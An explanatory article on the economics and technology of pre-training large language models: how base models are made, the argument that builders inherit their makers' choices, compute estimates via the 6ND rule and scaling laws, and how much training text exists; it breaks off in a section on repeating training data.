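# Who Can Pre-train a Large Language Model, and Who Controls the Base Model Others Build On

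## Base models and the argument that their users depend on their makers

A base model is a large language model at the end of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text one small piece at a time over hundreds of billions or even trillions of pieces. Nearly every chatbot and coding assistant starts from a base model. Few organisations make base models at the largest scale, but many people and firms build on them by paying for access or downloading a finished model.

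Since 2020, some researchers have argued that this arrangement makes everyone who builds on or uses a base model dependent on its maker's decisions, especially about which text to train on. Much of the worry is about bias, a systematic tilt in a model's outputs towards or against a group, viewpoint or language. Bias that enters during pre-training could appear in thousands of products whose builders never chose it.

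### How developers make a language model

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, define a language model by its training task: predicting how likely a token is, given the text around it. A token is the unit of text the model reads, usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one, so that on average it is somewhat shorter than an English word. Most current models see only the text that comes before. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training tries to make this quantity small:

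$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token, and $L$ is the loss, the model's average error. A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one that it assigned 0.01 adds about 4.6. The document itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can train on a large part of the web.

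The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction of small change to each parameter would lower the loss, then makes that change. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that set off the debate, has 175 billion parameters, and no one can read them as settings. Klein points out in *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?* that parameters in some earlier designs corresponded to specific features of a text, but those in large language models do not.

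A transformer, which Google introduced in 2017, is a way of arranging the parameters. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a second operation then transforms each list separately. The final layer produces a probability for every possible next token. To write text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The transformer's most important feature for later development, which The Next Web (2022) singles out, is that it can process long stretches of text in parallel. Many chips can therefore share the work, and a developer with more chips can train a bigger model.

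A base model, the product of pre-training, is good at continuing text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, compares two models' responses to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the base model, produced more requests of the same kind: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, began its reply with "People went to the moon". GPT-3's output is reasonable as a continuation, because a line like that request probably appears online in lists of exercises, where the most likely next line is another exercise. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, who said that predicting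 the next word is "very different than safely and effectively doing a task the user wants".

Post-training, which is everything the developer does to the model after pre-training, closes that gap. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes an early method. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. People then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

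Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Post-training is technically a form of fine-tuning, but here the term mostly means what other people do afterwards, such as when a hospital or a start-up trains a finished model on its own examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the usual size of such a dataset at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. The lightest form of adaptation changes no parameters. A user writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, into the prompt, which is the text the model continues.

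### Where the argument came from

Prompting made GPT-3 a product. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same general design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. The largest model also gained more from examples in the prompt than the smaller ones did. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The higher score beat systems fine-tuned for the task. An outsider with no training data and no machine learning staff could therefore get useful work out of the model by writing a prompt.

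OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters. In June 2020 it began to sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* pointed out that customers could not see the model's internal details. OpenAI said at the launch that the revenue would help pay for its research. It also said that an API was safer, because a company can adjust access if harmful uses appear but can't do so for a model it has already published. OpenAI later repeated this safety argument to a US government agency.

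On September 22, 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3", which OpenAI had trained on a supercomputer in Microsoft's cloud. In the same announcement, Microsoft called AI a platform for others to build on, like the personal computer or the internet, and promised to make it available to everyone. OpenAI (2020) described the deal more cautiously, saying that Microsoft would license GPT-3 for its own products and services and that API customers would not be affected. Its statement does not use the word "exclusively" or "exclusive". The two accounts are consistent if the exclusive licence covered the model itself and not its output, though neither company said so explicitly.

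Luitse and Denkena, in *The great Transformer* (2021), treat the deal as the telling case in an argument about political economy. They write that large language models have become infrastructure for AI research and development, and that the technical path that led there is tied to the business model of the big technology companies and shifts power further towards them. In their account, Google's transformer started a race for ever bigger models. Paid API access and exclusive licensing then turned the results into commodities, in a field increasingly divided by access to large-scale computing. Luitse and Denkena warn of monopoly and dependency.

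Bender and colleagues argued that even a very large sample of the web does not represent humanity, because each step in producing it leaves people out. Internet access is uneven. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering narrows the sample further. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the web pages that most resembled a reference collection of Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books, and nobody had measured what else that filter threw out. Bender and colleagues also warned of "value-lock", in which technology fixes older and less inclusive ways of talking in place because retraining costs too much for a model to keep up with social change. A dataset that nobody documented at the start and that has grown too big to document later carries what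 they called "documentation debt". They recommended budgeting for documentation and collecting only as much text as the budget would cover.

The best-known version of the inheritance claim is in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by a Stanford group of more than a hundred people (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). The paper coined "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The term covers image models as well as language models. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) says the group also considered "base model", but chose "foundation" partly because a foundation is by itself unfinished. The group's central observation was homogenisation: almost all of the best language systems of the day were adapted from a few models such as Google's BERT. An improvement to one of these models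 reaches everything built on it, but "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models". The group compared this to a faulty part that goes into many makes of car or aeroplane.

The report's chapter on ethics is much more careful than the blunt sentence that people who cite the report tend to quote. The chapter calls for more research into whether shared training data really causes uniform failures in the adapted models, and allows that developers might remove a bad behaviour during adaptation. It also says that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if whoever deploys it takes precautions.

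Later writers extended the argument. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, described a possible future in which a few very large models, controlled by a few corporations, replace many specialised ones. Klein asked whether any community, or even a consortium of communities, could own and govern as much text as a new model requires. *Foundation models are platform models* (2024) argued that prompting makes these models programmable and so turns them into platforms, which lock in their users. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argued that model makers were dependent too, because OpenAI and Anthropic needed Microsoft and Amazon for computing power.

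### The argument in five claims

None of these authors sets the whole thing out as a chain, but their points fit together as one.

1. Capability needs scale. A model becomes more capable mainly through more parameters, more text and more computation, so a small model can't match a large one. Bommasani and colleagues add that some abilities, such as learning a task from examples in the prompt, had shown up only in models of sufficient size.
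2. Scale needs resources that few have. Money and chips are the obvious ones, but skilled staff count too. When Meta trained OPT-175B, its answer to GPT-3, on 992 high-end chips, its logbook filled up with server crashes and hardware failures, as The Next Web reported, and the team had to restart the run several times.
3. So few organisations make leading base models. In 2021 Bommasani and colleagues found that building them was almost exclusively the work of industry, and they expected the barrier to entry to keep rising.
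4. Choices made in pre-training persist in what others build on top. What the developer included, left out or repeated still shows in the behaviour of the fine-tuned model and the finished product.
5. Those who build on top can neither see those choices nor undo them.

Full dependence requires all five claims. Claims 1 to 3 concern who supplies base models, and claims 4 and 5 concern what builders get from them. Either group could be true without the other. If a little fine-tuning removed the effects of pre-training choices, the dominance of a few suppliers would still be a problem of market power, but builders would inherit almost no bias. If those effects persisted but there were hundreds of good base models, an unhappy builder could switch to another.

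Claims 4 and 5 also have stronger and weaker versions, and the difference matters a good deal. "Persist" may mean that every defect reaches every product, or only that researchers can still find traces of some defects. "Undo" may mean removing a tilt from the parameters, or only keeping it from reaching users.

### Four kinds of control

"Who controls the model" is also several questions. They are easy to tell apart in the history of GPT-3, though it is long out of date as a product and access terms now vary widely between developers.

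The maker of a base model first decides what text to train it on. Brown and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-3 more heavily on the datasets it regarded as higher in quality, rather than in proportion to their size. Web pages linked from Reddit made up 19 billion of about 499 billion tokens, or about 4%, but supplied 22% of the training examples. Filtered pages from the general web crawl made up about 82% of the collection but 60% of the examples. Customers had no say in these proportions. Even OpenAI was stuck with the training text once training had started. A bug had left some test questions in it, and the team judged that retraining would cost too much.

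Users may also have only partial knowledge of a base model's training data. OpenAI published the names, sizes and sampling weights of GPT-3's datasets but not their text. It described two of them, which together supplied about 16% of the training examples, only as collections of books from the internet. Outsiders could therefore discuss the data mix in general terms but could not check whether it included a given book or website.

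Changing the model means altering its parameters, as fine-tuning does, so a customer who can only write prompts or filter outputs cannot change it. Changing a model gives less control than deciding what goes into it, because the changes start from whatever pre-training produced. Bommasani and colleagues similarly point out that access to a finished model may be enough for researchers to find a bias but not to work out a way of training that avoids it.

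Some makers can withdraw a model from people who already use it. OpenAI openly claimed this power in 2020, when it said it would cut off customers who used its API for harassment, spam or similar ends, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. It had no such power over GPT-2 because it had released the model's full parameters in 2019, though it kept the dataset private. Anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could change it and keep it for good, but couldn't look up what OpenAI had trained it on.

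## How much computation pre-training takes

The argument's first two claims, that capability needs scale and that scale needs resources few have, are about quantities. Computation comes first here because the number of chips, the training time and most of the cost follow from it. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can calculate the total with one line of arithmetic.

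### The 6ND rule

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the estimate that most of the field now uses:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the training computation in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

Two of the six operations belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the program adds the result to a running sum, so the forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. Brown and colleagues explain that the backward pass involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how the loss depends on each parameter, and the other finds how it depends on the numbers passing between layers, which the program needs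 to continue to the previous layer.

The rule leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with earlier ones. That work uses no parameters and grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues put the full forward pass at

$$2N + 2\, n_{\text{layer}}\, n_{\text{ctx}}\, d_{\text{model}}$$

operations per token, where $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the number of tokens in view and $d_{\text{model}}$ the length of each token's list of numbers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the figures for Llama 3.1 405B: 126 layers and lists of 16,384 numbers. At the 8,000-token length that Meta used for standard pre-training, the second term adds about 4% to the first. At the 128,000-token length of a later stage it adds up to two-thirds, so the rule works much less well for training on very long texts.

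The error is small for ordinary lengths. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times $6ND$.

A larger omission is that the rule covers only the one successful run, and not experiments, abandoned runs, post-training or the computation a bigger model used to write some of the training text. The rule also counts only the arithmetic that the model requires, although chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Meta's chips ran at 38–43% of their theoretical speed, a share known as utilisation.

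### Three worked examples

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Brown and colleagues report $3.14 \times 10^{23}$, because they use the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released four years later, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

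$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) = 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is 120 times as much computation as GPT-3 took. Most of the increase came from training on more text. The model is 2.3 times as large as GPT-3, but it trained on 52 times as many tokens.

The third example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is about 33 times too high because the model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for any given token.

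V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token in a layer goes through the same attention step and then the same second operation. A mixture-of-experts layer holds many versions of that second operation, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token, and the program sends the token only to the few that score highest. DeepSeek's design also includes shared experts that process every token, and in the first few layers it replaces the router's scores with a fixed rule based on the token's identity. All 1.6 trillion parameters have to be in memory somewhere, but each token uses only 49 billion of them, or about 3%. These are the active parameters, and they are what $N$ should mean here:

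$$6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) = 9.7 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

V4-Pro therefore took about a quarter of the pre-training computation of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model two years older. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.4 on reasoning, and the company estimates that it is three to six months behind the frontier. Post-training accounts for part of this performance, but the result still makes it hard to use FLOP to compare the capability of models with different designs or from different years. Inactive parameters also affect capability. DeepSeek trained a second model, V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and attributes its weaker knowledge scores to its smaller size.

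One difficulty in training a mixture-of-experts model is keeping the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts. Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3 because it expected training to be more stable.

### Scaling laws

With a fixed budget, a developer who doubles the size of a model must halve the amount of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss for each choice. Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this one:

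$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The published values are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can foresee exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited text.

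To find the best split, replace $D$ with $C/6N$, so that the loss depends on $N$ alone, and set the derivative to zero. The result is

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At this point, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Combining this with $6ND = C$ gives the optimal sizes:

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

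The exponents are about 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated them in two ways that don't rely on the formula. They compared training runs of different lengths to find the best result at each level of computation, and they trained models of many sizes with nine fixed amounts of computation to see which size did best. Both methods gave exponents within 0.01 of 0.5. A developer with ten times the computation should therefore make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

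This contradicted the advice developers had been following. Kaplan and colleagues had found exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for the amount of text, so a developer with ten times the computation should train a model more than five times larger on less than twice as much text. Developers built bigger models, and trained most of the largest ones of the time on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

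DeepMind tested the new rule by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, with about the same computation as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. This is only one pair of large runs, and DeepMind also changed the optimiser, but the gap is wide and Chinchilla also did better on nearly every other test in the paper.

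Researchers understand fairly well why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer. Hoffmann and colleagues blame the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and should shrink the steps towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models and read off losses partway through, when the steps were still large, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's team also skewed the result by not counting the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers and back. Leaving them out understates the size of a 5-million-parameter model by 94% but that of a 900-million-parameter model by only 8%, so the best model size seems to rise faster with the budget than it really does.

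Hoffmann's formula turned out to have errors of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours from a published chart, then fitted the formula again. They work at Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development. The original constants fitted the recovered data badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The published margin of error was also so narrow that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify. One of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper made matters worse. The corrected law is

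$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The table shows what each version recommends for Gopher's budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The figures for Kaplan and colleagues extrapolate from their recommendation at $10^{21}$ FLOP using their exponent.

| Source | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
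| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 480 billion | 0.2 trillion | 0.4 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, from training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, from the formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 60 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.49 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The correction left the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter intact but changed the constants that many later papers copied. The rule isn't universal. From experiments on its own data, Meta estimated an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta also found that at large compute budgets the loss hardly changes near the optimum, so a moderate error in the split between parameters and tokens makes little difference. Even a large error may waste less computation than one would expect. By the corrected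 law, a better split could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 60% of its computation.

The law matters most to the argument about dependence because it implies diminishing returns. If developers always choose the best split, the part of the loss above $E$ shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.18}$. Ten times the computation removes about a third of that part, and halving it takes nearly 50 times the computation. An organisation with a tenth of the leader's budget therefore has a higher loss by a predictable and fairly modest amount, but it can't close the gap with small increases in spending.

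How much a given loss matters to users is harder to establish. Meta used its small experimental models and the older Llama 2 family to fit the relationship between loss and accuracy on a test of science questions. It then used runs of at most $10^{22}$ FLOP to predict the score of its 405-billion-parameter model, and the prediction was only slightly too low. This supports the claim that capability grows with scale, at least while the data and training method stay the same.

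### Why developers train past the optimum

The optimum in these laws is the lowest loss for a given amount of training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this leaves out the model's later use, when it may answer millions of people a day. Each token that a model reads or writes in use takes about $2N$ operations, so a smaller model needs less computation every time someone uses it. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), Meta made this argument for its first Llama models and trained them on more text than was optimal under the Chinchilla rule.

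Under the corrected law, the best model for Gopher's computation budget has 72 billion parameters. A model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as much text, which takes 26% more computation. Each use then takes half as much computation, so the smaller model needs less in total once users have put about 2 trillion tokens through it. Shrinking the model further soon stops being worthwhile, because a model a quarter of the original size would need 18 times the text and 4.5 times the computation to train to the same loss.

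| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
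| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ |

The last row comes from *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data. Qwen3-1.7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took more computation to train. A model small enough to run on a laptop can therefore still need more computation to pre-train than most organisations have. The ratio for V4-Pro isn't directly comparable with the rule of 20, because researchers derived that rule from dense models.

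Training like this uses up text quickly. The scaling laws also assume that the model sees little of that text more than once, so the useful amount of computation depends on how much text is available.

### Estimating undisclosed runs

Many developers no longer publish the parameter and training token counts used in the 6ND rule. Epoch AI uses several methods to estimate the training computation of their models, depending on what the developers have disclosed.

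If the hardware is known, Epoch AI can estimate the computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. At that rate, the model's $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 67 days. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

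Training compute sometimes has to be estimated from a developer's remark about cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate that training took $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP.

When even that is missing, Epoch AI estimates computation from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models whose computation is known and reads off the computation that matches the score of the model in question. It then takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true figure for each known model in turn and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ and the true figure was $1.0 \times 10^{24}$. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning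 models, because their scores also depend on how much computation they use when answering.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, a threshold that also appears in European law. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of these was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Public information about training computation is therefore weakest for the companies with the most widely used base models.

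### How large the largest runs are

Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% range of four to six), doubling roughly every five months. By its estimates, the first model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's extrapolation puts the number of such models at about 30 by the start of 2027. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, nearly 1,600 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

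Outside estimates for the largest pre-training runs behind 2026 models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, are around $10^{27}$ FLOP. These estimates start from the computing power that a leading company could plausibly have set aside. For instance, 200,000 H100s doing low-precision arithmetic at 40% utilisation would perform about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ operations in three months. The developers have not confirmed these figures, which could easily be off by a factor of two if the assumed number of chips or length of the run is wrong. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have reached about $1.7 \times 10^{27}$ by spring 2026, so the estimates are roughly in line with the trend.

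The largest run does not necessarily produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any model before it, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect xAI lacked training methods its rivals had discovered through experiments. If so, a newcomer with enough money can pay for the largest training run and still not produce the best model.

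### Pre-training and post-training

Most language models received about 100 times more computation in pre-training than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). For years, developers could therefore mostly ignore post-training when they added up computation.

That changed around September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program scores the model's many attempts at each problem. Epoch AI estimates that tripling the computation for this stage helped at least as much as tripling it for pre-training, and added far less computation because the stage had been so small. It also estimates that the new methods could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training,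 though it calls that figure rough because the data are limited and the result varies between benchmarks.

Each earlier generation of GPT had used around 100 times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI got better returns from extending post-training on a smaller model. Doing the same on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required experiments and problems to train on that OpenAI did not have time to prepare, with Anthropic ahead in coding. This account is plausible, but Epoch AI inferred it from outside OpenAI, and the underlying numbers are shaky. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 puts GPT-4.5 at $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about an eighth of its later figure for Grok 4, while its article on GPT-5 expects GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 to have used nearly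 the same amount of computation.

The article also notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's computation. The computation used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year in that period. So for a while, an organisation could compete at the top without making the largest base model, as long as it knew how to do the later training.

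Epoch AI did not expect this to last. By one estimate, computation for reasoning training could grow tenfold every four months. It would then soon make up a large part of the total, and increasing it further would require more total computation. Epoch AI therefore predicted that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with more computation than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. The outside estimates of $10^{27}$ FLOP for 2026 are consistent with a return to large pre-training runs, but they can't confirm the forecast for GPT-6.

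*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives a version of the 6ND rule for reinforcement learning. Generating an attempt takes about $2N$ operations per token, because it needs only forward passes, and training on it takes another $6N$. The total is $8NT$ for $T$ tokens of attempts, or $10NT$ if the developer also runs a reference copy of the model to keep the new one from drifting too far. At $8NT$, reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take as much computation as its pre-training only after the model had generated about 25 trillion tokens. It would match pre-training in chip time sooner, because generating text one token at a time uses the hardware less efficiently than processing existing text.

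DeepSeek's method shows how hard the two stages are becoming to compare. The company trained separate specialist models from its base model in mathematics, coding, the use of software tools and other areas, applying reinforcement learning to each. It then trained a single model to imitate them all, a process called distillation. The computation behind the released model includes the training of every specialist, but the figure of $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP covers only the base model.

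## How much text pre-training takes and where it comes from

Pre-training datasets have grown along with the computation. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, released less than six years later, on 33 trillion, or 110 times as many.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that a token of English is about 0.8 words. At that rate, V4-Pro's training text is 26 trillion words, equivalent to 264 million books of 100,000 words each. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 600,000 years to finish it. The conversion is rough because much of the text is computer code, mathematics or Chinese.

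| Model | Released | Training tokens | Equivalent in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 trillion | 2.4 million |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 11 million |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 16 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 125 million |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 288 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion | 264 million |

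Epoch AI estimates that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year over the long run, but the disclosed sizes have hardly changed since spring 2025. Epoch does list one much larger figure, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this is hard to believe because it lists only 23 trillion for a smaller model in the same family released the same day.

The leading American companies may well have trained on more text without publishing the amount. Outside estimates put the largest runs of 2026 at around $10^{27}$ FLOP. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would use about 58 trillion tokens.

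### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, revised their paper in 2024 with a new estimate of all the public text that people have written. They start from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. They take the average amount of plain text on a page from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training datasets draw on. The arithmetic is short:

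$$\frac{(2.5 \times 10^{11}\ \text{pages}) \times (7{,}000\ \text{bytes per page})}{4\ \text{bytes per token}} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

Every input is uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A simulation that accounts for this uncertainty gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. As a check, adding up estimates of how much text internet users upload each year gives 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines can't reach.

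Most of that text is poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10% to 40% of it without losing much performance. They base this range on experiments in which researchers filtered web data more and more strictly. They then multiply the usable amount by up to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once. *Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, puts this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

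The paper estimates demand by averaging two projections. One extends the historical growth in dataset size, which it estimates at 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from the computation developers will probably be able to afford and assumes the optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In this projection, demand meets supply between 2026 and 2032. The median is 2028, or about a year earlier if developers train well past that ratio.

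An earlier version of this forecast, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?*, wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, with central estimates in 2024. The later version estimates a larger supply, partly because experiments had since shown that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than hand-picked collections.

At the end of 2026, the newer forecast looks reasonable. It started from datasets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, so growth of 2.4 times a year would give 58 trillion in 2026. Disclosed datasets are smaller than that, though the estimate for undisclosed runs happens to match it. If datasets grew at the same rate from V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, they would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion in late 2028. But the true stock could be a third of that or three times as much, and disclosed dataset sizes have been flat since 2025,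 so the growth rate may not hold.

New writing won't change the date much. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite figures showing that web text grows 3% a year while the computation spent on pre-training grows fourfold. Much of the new text also isn't written by people. Jassem (2026), in *Creeping AI*, reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. Paying people to write more would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

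### Repeating the same text

The cheapest remedy is to use the text again. One full pass through a dataset is an epoch, and until recently most developers of large models trained for about one. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what further passes are worth. If $U$ is the amount of unique text and $R$ the number of passes after the first, they estimate that the training is worth this much fresh text:

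$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

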